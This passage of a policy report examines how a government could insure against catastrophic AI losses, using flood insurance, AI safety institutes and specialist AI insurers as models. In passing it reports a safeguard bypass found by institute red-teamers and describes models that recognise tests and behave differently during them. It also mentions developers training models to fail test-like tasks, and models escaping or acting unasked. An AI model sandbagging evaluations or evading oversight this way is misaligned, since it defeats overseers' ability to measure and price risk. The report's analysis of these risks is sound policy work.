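The complaints after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 were that companies paid out too little federal money. In one case, an engineer inspected a house in Long Beach, New York, and found that the storm had damaged its structure. A colleague who had not visited the house rewrote the report to blame long-term deterioration. A federal magistrate judge exposed the change in 2014, and the next year FEMA offered more than 140,000 Sandy policyholders a review of their claims.

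A common explanation is that FEMA's auditors could make a company repay the excess if it overpaid a claim, but companies faced little penalty for underpaying. FEMA also covered most of the companies' legal costs. Under the current contract, it does not cover them in several situations, including when a company recklessly disregards its duties.

There were serious complaints after both Katrina, when the agent's own money was at stake in the decision, and Sandy, when it mostly wasn't. Putting an agent's money at risk can make its judgment worse if it can move a loss onto someone else. This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a flaw in one model led to a hundred losses of $220 million each, and private insurers covered the first $500 million of each accident. The insurers would owe $22 billion if every loss counted as a separate accident, but only $500 million if all of them counted as one,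 with the developers and the government paying the rest. A company that insures the first layer should not also decide how many accidents there were.

In 2009 GAO also found that FEMA had overpaid six flood insurance companies by $327 million, or 16.5%, between 2005 and 2007, compared with what the work had cost them. In 2012 Congress told FEMA to develop a way to base the payments on actual flood expenses, but the 2027 contract still uses averages from other kinds of property insurance.

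For crop insurance, GAO estimated in 2017 that a reasonable return for the companies was 9.6%, while the target in their agreement with the government was 14.5%. Congress had made this hard to change in its 2014 farm law, which told the Department of Agriculture to keep any renegotiation roughly budget neutral and so protected the companies' expected income. This looks like mild regulatory capture, achieved through public legislation. A single reinsurer running an AI backstop would have a similar interest in lobbying over its contract, and the government might have no other company ready to take over.

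The Homeland Security Department's inspector general concluded in 2016 that FEMA did not adequately supervise the flood companies either. Supervision is difficult partly because the companies hire vendors to do much of the work. FEMA's *WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement* (2025), the previous year's contract, was the first to require each company to submit a plan for overseeing its vendors.

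Federal programs that use private agents are still exposed to funding lapses and short-term renewals in Washington. FEMA moved the start of the 2027 contract from October 1 to December 1, 2026, because a lapse in its department's funding had delayed publication, according to congress.wiki's copy of the official notice, *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP); Assistance to Private Sector Property Insurers*. Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, reports that Congress had renewed the whole program for only a few months. If the program's authority lapses, FEMA can order companies to stop issuing policies immediately. An AI developer whose cover depended on such renewals might have to choose between pausing work and operating uninsured.

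### Reinsurers who price part of the flood risk

The flood program has also paid for a different kind of judgment, that of reinsurers. In January 2017 FEMA paid them $150 million for about $1 billion of cover, and Hurricane Harvey used up all of it that August. FEMA still found sellers afterward, and in 2019 it bought $1.3 billion of cover from 28 carriers (Insurance Journal, *FEMA Renews $1.3 Billion Reinsurance Program with 28 Carriers*, 2019). For 2025 it paid $139.9 million for $757.8 million of cover from 27 reinsurers (FEMA, 2025).

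For 2025, 27 reinsurers agreed to pay about 12% of losses between $7 billion and $9 billion from a single flood, and about 26% of losses between $9 billion and $11 billion. FEMA kept the rest. It paid the reinsurers about 18.5 cents per dollar of cover, so if they expected to make a profit, they expected to pay out less than that in an average year. FEMA can compare this upper limit with its own estimate of the average yearly payout.

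FEMA (2024) reported a 2024 price of 19.5 cents per dollar of cover, for $619.5 million of cover from 18 reinsurers. The price fell for 2025 even though Hurricane Helene had nearly triggered the 2024 cover. In January 2025 FEMA estimated its Helene losses at $6.75 billion, below the $7 billion threshold, according to the trade publication Artemis. Perhaps the reinsurers learned little from Helene that they had not already allowed for. The larger number of reinsurers may also have pushed the price down.

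FEMA has also sold catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest, and lose some or all of their money if flood losses pass a set threshold. The bonds trade, so their prices change as people learn more. Artemis' *FloodSmart Re cat bonds extended further* reports that after Helene, buyers were offering 40 to 50 cents on the dollar for bonds with a $7 billion threshold, while similar bonds with an $8 billion threshold traded above face value. FEMA was still revising its own estimate, but traders evidently expected the final loss to fall between the two thresholds.

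These purchases covered only part of the program's losses within a middle range. The 2025 coverage stopped at $11 billion in losses, while Katrina cost the program about $16 billion. The program was more than $22 billion in debt in mid-2026, even though Congress had canceled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. The government didn't get an outside price for the risk of the very worst flood losses, although reinsurers understand floods far better than AI.

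FEMA may no longer be buying reinsurance. It stopped sponsoring catastrophe bonds in 2025, after starting work on a new one, and by March 2026 Artemis had found no sign of a reinsurance purchase for that year.

### Three ways to hire a reinsurer for AI

A government could pay a reinsurer a fee to run an AI backstop, require the reinsurer to share the losses, or sell it a small part of the risk at a price set by competing bids. Only competing bids both give the reinsurer a good reason to judge each developer accurately and let the government see that judgment. Any losses the reinsurer shares must be in the same layer that the government covers.

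Under the flood model, the reinsurer would inspect developers, collect their premiums and settle claims in return for a fixed fee. This would be useful after an accident with thousands of victims, when a government would need trained claims staff quickly. But a fixed fee gives the reinsurer much less reason to be strict before an accident. If a developer had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance that a ten-year contract ended without one, so a lenient reinsurer would probably collect every payment and look competent. Some reinsurers would still be careful to protect their reputations, but a government can't tell in advance which ones.

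If the government's layer again starts at $20 billion, a reinsurer with a 10% share of that layer would pay $1 billion after a $30 billion accident. If it rated a developer's yearly chance of such an accident at one in a thousand when it was really one in a hundred, it would undercharge for its share by $9 million a year. It could then justify spending several million dollars on testers to avoid the mistake. With a 1% share, the same mistake would cost it only $900,000 a year, and it might not hire them.

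The details of the crop agreement show how easily this incentive could fail. If officials set the price, the reinsurer mainly gains by identifying undercharged developers and, if the contract allows, avoiding them. If it keeps most of the gains and few of the losses, it can profit from business that loses money overall. An AI agreement would need to give the reinsurer the same percentage of gains as of losses and let it set the price. But if cover were compulsory and only one reinsurer offered it, that reinsurer could charge almost anything.

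The government could deal with that problem by having several reinsurers compete for 10% of its layer for each developer, then using the winning price to decide what to charge for the other 90%. If the lowest bid for a $1 billion slice were $20 million a year, the same rate on the government's $9 billion would come to $180 million a year.

That charge would probably overstate the expected loss. At odds of one in a hundred, the expected loss on the slice is only $10 million, but reinsurers would add a large margin for capital and for their own uncertainty. The government could charge less and still learn from the differences between bids. Bids of $30 million for one developer and $10 million for another would suggest that the first is much more dangerous, even if both prices were inflated. A formula like the FDIC's could not make this comparison with only five developers.

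The slice would have to extend as high as the government's own promise, or at least to a very high limit. A reinsurer that stopped paying at $21 billion would have no more reason than a first-layer insurer to care how much worse an accident could get. Reinsurers could also go bankrupt in the disaster they were supposed to help pay for, especially if it also caused losses on their other policies. To prevent this, the government could require money in advance, as it did from its bond investors, but that would raise the price.

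The main doubt is whether anyone would bid. Five slices of $1 billion each would total more than six times the reinsurance that 27 companies sold FEMA in 2025, and one slice would be more than three times OpenAI's reported coverage. Smaller slices would be easier to sell but would give each buyer less reason to pay for testing. Reinsurers often handle this by letting one of them examine a risk and propose terms that the others accept. That lead reinsurer would need a slice large enough to justify the examination, and the others would provide money without assessing the risk separately.

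Letting private insurers choose developers first would also leave the government with those they considered underpriced. The review council's report of May 2026 suggested a marketplace like this for flood insurance, according to Flow (2026), a company that sells private flood insurance and would benefit. Customers would go to a private insurer if it offered a price within 10% of FEMA's, and FEMA would take the rest. For AI, making reinsurers bid on every developer or none would keep them from leaving the underpriced ones to the government.

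An agent for the backstop would see developers' unreleased models, internal tests and security weaknesses, and some reinsurers already sell their own AI policies. FEMA bars companies that run federal flood insurance from using the program's non-public information in their other business, and an AI contract would need the same rule. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an underwriter who has learned that a developer's safeguards are poor can't forget it when that developer, or one of its customers, asks for a private policy.

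## AI safety institutes as assessors

A reinsurer bidding for a share of an AI backstop would need people who can test frontier models, and governments already employ some. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the developers, often before release. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, can demand access. None of these bodies has had to set an insurance price based on test results.

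### Three bodies with different powers

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research and tests on severe risks | Voluntary standards and tests, mostly on national security | Enforcing the EU's AI Act |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 125, many of them lawyers and policy officials |
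| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal right |
| Penalties | None | None | Fines, and orders to withdraw a model |

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute inside its technology department in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute is not a regulator, and no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model. The government said from the start that the institute would not certify any system as safe, but an insurer deciding whether to admit a developer would want something close to certification.

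CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. This fall it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name is still more familiar. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computers.

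OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the center their major new models before and after release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Some developers supply versions with reduced safeguards so testers can see what the model itself can do. In an executive order on June 2, 2026, the White House asked for early access to new models but left the decision to the developers.

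The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk," which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can also order a model off the European market.

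These powers are four months old, and the office has bought much of its technical help from outside, including through a tender worth about €9 million. The Act also mainly concerns models offered in Europe, so it might not apply to a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were undergoing tests.

An insurer would need an assessor with both testers and the power to compel developers to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute has the most testers for its size but lacks that power, while the European AI Office has the power but fewer testers.

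### What a test produces

The results of the UK institute's 2026 cyber tests are among the most detailed that any government has published about a frontier model. Some of the tests take place on a cyber range, a computer network that the testers build to be attacked. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

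The testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that underwriters could not get access to, was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

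An underwriter could conclude from these results that two developers had models able to carry out a long attack alone, which no developer had a few months earlier. The difference between three successes and two in ten attempts is too small to rank the two models. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from about 3% to 56%. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 20%, the testers would have to run each model about 300 times.

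The range was also easier than a real target, with no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Other conditions made the score too low, since models got further when testers let them use more tokens, and an attacker with money could pay for more attempts.

Scores also go out of date quickly. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Because both versions had the same name, a policy that listed "Mythos Preview" as the insured model would have covered them at one price.

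### From a score to a premium

Suppose the only danger were that criminals or a hostile state used a model for a cyberattack, and that the worst case was the $30 billion accident from the earlier examples, of which the government would pay $10 billion. The pure premium for the government's layer would then be

attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attack succeeds × chance that a successful attack causes the $30 billion loss × chance that the developer is legally responsible × $10 billion

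The cyber range helps with only the third term, and nobody has good figures for the others. The table keeps the test score the same and varies each of the other four by a factor of four. All the figures except the score are invented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year by capable attackers | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds (the test score) | 30% | 30% |
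| Chance that a successful attack causes the $30 billion loss | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that the developer is legally responsible | 25% | 100% |
| Pure premium for the government's layer | $187,500 | $48 million |

The high estimate is 256 times the low one, though none of the individual disagreements is unreasonable. Moving the score across the whole range consistent with three successes in ten attempts would change the premium only about tenfold.

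The number of attempts depends on who wants to attack and whether they already have other means. Police and intelligence agencies know more about this than model testers do. The cyber range doesn't measure it, because the testers tell the model to attack.

Safeguards are easier to test, and the UK institute does test them. In six hours, its staff found a way around GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking that worked on every harmful request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the protections, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. An underwriter relying on this test wouldn't know whether the safeguards customers were about to use were effective. Even effective safeguards wouldn't protect against someone who stole the model itself, because the thief could remove them.

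The damage from a cyberattack depends mostly on the target. Taking over one company's network might cost it a few million dollars, while the same attack on software that thousands of companies share could cost billions. The range simulates only one company's network, so it doesn't help estimate losses that accumulate across many companies.

The last step is to estimate how much responsibility a court would assign to the developer. If criminals could have done the same thing with a rival's model, or a free one, a court might decide the developer had contributed little to the harm. The developer's responsibility could therefore fall as competitors' models improve, even if its own model stayed the same. A statute could settle the question in advance, as the Price-Anderson Act largely does for reactor accidents, and an underwriter could then leave this step out.

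Cyberattacks by outsiders are also the easiest case to assess. If the model itself escapes, an analyst has no criminals' attempts to count, and the first term becomes the chance that the model tries something nobody asked it to do. A test in which people instruct a model to attack can show that it is able to, but provides little evidence about whether it would do so without being asked.

As with bank premiums, dividing a bill among developers is easier than setting its total. The damage from a given attack and the state of the law are roughly the same for all developers, so they don't affect each one's share. If two developers' models had equal scores but one company's safeguards failed four times as often, that company should pay about four times as much, and probably more, since attackers would prefer its model. The institutes could realistically offer an insurer this kind of comparison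 soon.

### Summary scores from secret tests

The performance tests that Trout and colleagues want underwriters to use resemble the penetration tests of cyber insurance, in which hired hackers try to break into a customer's systems. Private firms could run most of them, but not the classified ones. The government would release only summary scores from those, because a detailed report on how well a model helps to build a biological weapon would be useful to someone building one.

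Testers with security clearances might measure how much a model helps people of a given skill level at each stage of making a weapon. They would publish nothing, but would give approved insurers one of, say, three grades: the model helps no more than a search engine, it saves experts time, or it lets non-experts do what they otherwise couldn't. An insurer could charge more for the second grade and refuse to cover the third unless the developer had strong safeguards.

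A private company couldn't produce these grades because it has no access to classified information about weapons programs, and few insurers would want the legal risk of holding that information. The institutes can also take part in tests before a model goes on sale, when an underwriter can still change the terms.

A grade this coarse would often be the same for every leading developer, so it would do little to separate them. Insurers would also all rely on one judgment, so if the testers were wrong, every insurer would be wrong in the same direction. This would be worst for the correlated losses that a backstop exists to pay. A developer would also have trouble disputing a grade based on evidence it wasn't allowed to see, even if the grade made it owe tens of millions of dollars a year. To help with this, officials could let some of the developer's staff get clearances, or ask a second cleared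 team to repeat the test.

The proposal is more useful for private insurers and an industry mutual than for the backstop itself. The government already has the full results, so it doesn't need a summary to price its own layer. Its intelligence agencies can also estimate how many groups are trying to build such weapons. A small office with security clearance could use both to estimate the first and third terms of the formula together, whereas an insurer that received only a grade would have to guess the number of attempts. A developer would still want legal protection for whatever it handed over, and that depends on information law.

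### The Great American AI Act draft

CAISI would need more money to do any of this. The most serious attempt to provide it came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times its present budget and somewhat more than the British institute's. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows and collect fees from large developers and the companies that check them.

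Those companies are independent verification organizations, private bodies that would have audited each developer with more than $500 million in revenue and judged whether its safety plan was adequate. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed them, received their reports and revoked a license if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The sponsors preferred private verifiers to a federal regulator because private bodies would be "inherently more agile," according to a question-and-answer sheet from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). CAISI would still have tested some models itself, but the verifiers would have made the company-by-company assessments that an underwriter needs.

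The verifiers would also have been immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity would make it easier to find companies willing to do the work, but they would lose nothing directly if they passed a dangerous developer. It also covers only harm from the audited model in ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK institute's own tests led to unauthorized actions online, which raises the question of who should pay when an assessor's tests cause an accident.

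An insurer would have gained most from the reporting rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that all frontier developers, large or small, would have had to report critical safety incidents to CAISI's director. They would have had 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone might die. Over time, this would have given the government a record of near misses like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps for reactors. But the draft would have ended CAISI's authorities three years after it became law, according to Roll Call. The commission needed several decades to develop its tools for assessing risk.

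The 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 pieces, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The two parts that matter most for a backstop fared differently.

The first, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25 but put off deciding on funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The record from House Science Committee Republicans shows that Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have raised the center's authorization to $100 million. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

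The office of Rep. Foushee, a co-sponsor of the bill, says the center would measure risks from frontier AI and "support information exchange between federal and nonfederal entities" (2026). Insurers are nonfederal entities, so this might be enough to let the center share summary scores with them. The sponsors haven't said they had insurers in mind.

The second part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It took the licensing of verifiers away from CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them instead, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If both bills passed, one office would hold the government's test results and another would hold the verifiers' reports, and neither would have the job of setting a price.

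The FRONTIER Act would also make an underwriter's job harder because a verifier would have to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass this test while being more dangerous than a less useful one that failed. An insurer needs to know only the risk, so it would learn very little from a pass.

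The Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and no federal body could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. If insurance were compulsory, a developer denied cover by a federal insurer could argue that the denial amounted to a suspension order and that the insurer had no authority to issue one. Congress would have to write an exception for the backstop.

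By the start of December 2026, neither bill had become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her November 19 outline would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but she still hadn't published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that don't pass by early January lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan's version probably has a better chance than the original, but Congress would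 have to start over on the money for CAISI.

### Staff who could earn more elsewhere

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, which is a real advantage over private auditors, but they do depend on them for future jobs and often come from them. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the American institute, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to Anthropic. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI. Hiring from developers is how the institutes got capable people so quickly. The British institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but leading developers can pay several times that.

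The research on bank examiners found little sign that they go easy on future employers, and an AI tester may impress a developer most by finding a flaw that its own staff missed. A less obvious problem is that testers who come from one developer know its methods best but may share its assumptions about which dangers are realistic. Because the field has so few employers, a strict ban on moving to a developer for, say, two years would deter many good applicants. Higher pay of the kind the June draft allowed would probably help more.

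If test scores started to affect premiums, an institute employee who expected a job offer from a company would be helping to decide a premium of tens of millions of dollars. The institutes would then need rules like those financial regulators use, such as keeping people off a case once they have started talking to the company about a job.

### Access on the developer's terms

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer decides which version of a model to hand over for testing, how early and for how long, and it can stop taking part. A government that had promised billions of dollars in cover based on those tests would then still be committed but would no longer get the information it had relied on.

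A backstop could secure access to models for the institutes by making it a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum access, such as the final version of each major model at least a month before release, with safeguards switched off for some tests. A developer that refused would lose its cover or pay the highest price. This works well if developers want the cover badly or the law requires it. If cover is optional and the private market offers little, the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to go without.

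In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model whether or not the developer wants anything in return. But a legal right of access doesn't guarantee the help that willing developers have given the UK institute, which has included test requests, special versions of models and technical support. A company complying under threat of a fine might provide only what the law requires. The best arrangement would probably combine a legal right of access, for use in emergencies, with a discount for extra openness like the one the FDIC has proposed for banks.

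### Who directs the testers

CAISI's recent history is a reason for caution about tying a large public liability to its judgment. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting director since then, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

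In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs.

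The danger of political interference in a backstop is greatest when scores are secret. A White House official who wanted to help a favored developer, or punish one that had criticized the president, could easily have a grade changed by a point, and hardly anyone could notice. Published results are much harder to manipulate, because outside researchers can test the same model and compare. Where secrecy is unavoidable, the government could ask a second body to repeat some of the tests. The UK institute would be a good candidate, and H.R. 9363 would allow the American center to work with foreign institutes, but it would be hard to persuade Congress to let British officials influence what an American company pays for insurance.

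Governments also want their AI industries to grow. When Lutnick gave CAISI its current name in 2025, he told it to test American companies' products and also to guard those companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The second task would make it a strange choice to tell an American developer that its premium must double. Britain has a milder conflict of interest. On the day it renamed its institute, the department responsible for the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. If the department hopes Anthropic will invest in Britain, it has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

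The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so it has less to gain from leniency toward developers. But most of the companies it could fine are American, so a tough decision could quickly become a trade dispute, and the Commission might drop a justified case to avoid one.

### Candor once a score has a price

Developers cooperate with the institutes partly because the results have few consequences. An unflattering score may cause a few bad headlines, and the developer learns about a flaw in time to fix it. If the score instead fed into the high estimate in the table, a rise from 3 successes in 10 to 6 between versions of a model, as happened with Mythos Preview, would raise the developer's yearly bill for the government's layer from $48 million to $96 million.

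A developer could respond without lying. It could supply a slightly older version, give less advice on how to get the best out of the model, or argue over every test condition. It could also train the model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the test. Testers would find some of this, but only by taking time from their search for new dangers. They also face a difficulty that nuclear inspectors never had, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it without anyone at the company intending that.

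A capability score is a poor basis for setting a developer's charge, because the same skill that lets a model attack a network also helps customers defend one. Developers would pay more for making a better product. Charging for weak safeguards would be fairer and would reward developers for improving them. It would also give developers a reason to ask for more testing, because a good result could lower their charge.

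Some information should probably have no effect on premiums. Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a database of AI incidents modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots confidentially report their own mistakes. Pilots trust that system in large part because NASA runs it while another agency regulates the airlines. NIST, however, is CAISI's parent agency. If NIST promised developers confidentiality while CAISI supplied the scores that set their premiums, a cautious company lawyer would advise telling both as little as possible.

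## Specialist AI insurers and licensed private verifiers

Unlike the public institutes, a few private insurers already use tests of AI systems to set premiums. They sell policies written specifically for AI failures, mostly to companies that build products on other companies' models. A government that needs someone to judge the risk of frontier developers could start with these insurers, or with the private verifiers that some American states have begun to license.

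### How four insurers assess a customer

Munich Re has sold its AI policy, aiSure, since 2018. According to CSIS, the insurer and the customer agree on a performance target for one use of a model, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. Munich Re itself evaluated one of the tools it covers, which screens mortgage applications. If a lender's tool was supposed to wrongly reject no more than 2% of applicants but wrongly rejected 5%, the shortfall would be clear from the records and no court would need to establish it. This design would not suit a catastrophe, because a frontier model that helps someone break into a power company may still be performing as well as its maker promised.

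The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes its own standard, AIUC-1, and revises it every quarter. The standard covers companies that use or sell AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving money. AIUC insures an agent only after the customer earns certification, and the agent must pass standardized tests that outside testers run each quarter. To limit invented answers, for example, the standard calls for filters that check an agent's statements against source material, and for citations that users can see. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

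Armilla AI covers poor performance, invented or inaccurate answers and breaches of regulations. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026 with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, covers lawsuits against mid-sized and large companies that use generative AI. CSIS describes what these two cover but not how they test a customer. Testudo compiles data on lawsuits, which help estimate the cost of being sued but are of little use for judging whether a particular system is safe.

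| Insurer | What the policy covers | Highest limit per customer | Whose money is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model doing worse than an agreed target | $50 million | Munich Re's |
| AIUC | Failures of certified AI agents | $50 million | Backers in the Lloyd's market |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false answers, regulatory breaches | $25 million | Two Lloyd's syndicates, Chaucer and Axis |
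| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | At most $50 million | Insurers affiliated with Lloyd's |

Lloyd's is a London marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, take on risks. Armilla is a managing general agent, meaning that insurers let it choose customers and set terms on their behalf. The insurers pay most of the claims, although Armilla has the technical skill. They can withdraw their permission if losses mount, which gives Armilla a reason to judge risks carefully when claims arrive every year. That incentive would be much weaker for a risk that might produce no claims for decades and then a very large one.

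None of the four is publicly known to insure a frontier developer against an extreme event. Insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies, partly to reassure regulators and investors, according to the Journal report in the Hindustan Times. But a $50 million policy would cover one six-hundredth of the losses from a $30 billion accident, and OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover one-hundredth.

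A policy's wording can restrict cover as much as its limits do. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that replaces its models every few months would have to keep updating its list of covered models. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic has told investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior," so such an exclusion might leave it with no cover for its main product.

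### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues set out a formula for pricing AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the cost of a failure, the chance of one per use of the agent, and the number of uses, which together give the expected loss. The other three adjust that figure for the agent's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the chance that one flaw affects many customers at once.

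Tests give insurers some of the information about risk that they can't get from claims records. In a performance evaluation, testers run the agent under ordinary conditions and count its failures, which gives a probability of failure. In red teaming, they attack the agent to find the worst it can be made to do, which gives an upper limit on severity.

In a hypothetical example, an airline's AI customer service agent handles a million conversations a year. In 10,000 simulated conversations, it gives 20 wrong answers (0.2%) that would cost a customer money. If one in a hundred such answers leads to a claim, and each claim costs $800, the airline should expect 20 claims a year, totaling $16,000. An accumulation factor of 1.25 and a 20% profit margin bring the premium to $25,000, with no adjustment for system or sector.

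The true error rate could plausibly be from 0.12% to 0.31%, so the price might be too high or too low by around half. An insurer with hundreds of similar customers can tolerate that mispricing and correct it as claims arrive.

The method fails when the customer is the company that made the model. If people send the model 100 billion requests a year and the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand a year, there is one catastrophe per 100 trillion requests. Testers who ran 10,000 requests without a disaster could conclude only that the rate was probably below three in 10,000, which is 30 billion times the true rate. Testers of frontier models sensibly look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards instead, but an underwriter then has to guess how often those lead to a disaster.

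Severity is no easier to estimate. Red-teamers can find the worst thing an airline's agent could do because the airline limits what the agent can reach, perhaps to bookings and refunds. This is harder for a frontier model because thousands of companies connect it to systems its developer has never seen.

### Is the chatbot market a proving ground?

Trout and colleagues believe the market for insuring businesses that use AI agents will be the "proving ground" for insuring model developers against extreme losses. They expect insurance for developers to need many of the same things, including incident records, audits, technical tests and monitoring. With only a few developers to insure, insurers would have less reason to automate this work and could put more effort into preventing accidents at each one.

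Some of that seems right, since a tester who has spent years trying to trick agents into leaking data would be useful at OpenAI. But AIUC-1, the best-developed insurance standard, doesn't yet have controls for model providers, the companies a backstop would insure. And if ordinary insurers follow the report's advice to exclude losses from a failure in the underlying model, their policies won't cover the kind of loss they are supposed to be learning about.

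Over many claims, though, enforcing that exclusion could teach insurers how often each developer's model was at fault. To find out whether a model or its user caused a loss, a claims adjuster might run the same request on the model without the customer's software and check the customer's data and instructions for mistakes. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work, so insurers might learn slowly.

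They also hope that model providers will eventually share data about their business customers with insurers, such as which model version a customer uses and whether its content filters are on. This would make policies for small companies much cheaper to write. It would also make insurers depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for information, which would be uncomfortable for insurers that might later have to tell either company that it is dangerous.

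Criminal misuse of AI is a further problem. The report concedes that insurers will always struggle to control or price it, yet several of the worst cases the report describes, such as bioterrorism, begin with such misuse.

Trout's earlier article gives another reason to doubt that success with chatbots would predict success with developers. He argues that insurers can do least to improve safety where the risks are small or the victims are customers, because companies already lose business when their products fail, and can do most about catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers will usually complain about a bad chatbot whatever the seller's insurer does, so if chatbots improve, it will be hard to tell how much the insurers contributed.

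AIUC has an interest in the proving-ground claim, since it sells in the first market and would gain if governments thought this qualified it for the second. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work there, and one of its founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. The report discloses the conflict where it compares AIUC-1 with rival standards, and the other authors take no position on which standard is better. The report presents the proving-ground claim as a belief and does not test it. Testing skills would probably carry over in part, but the ability to set a price mostly would not, because it depends on having many customers and frequent claims.

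### What cyber insurance did and didn't do

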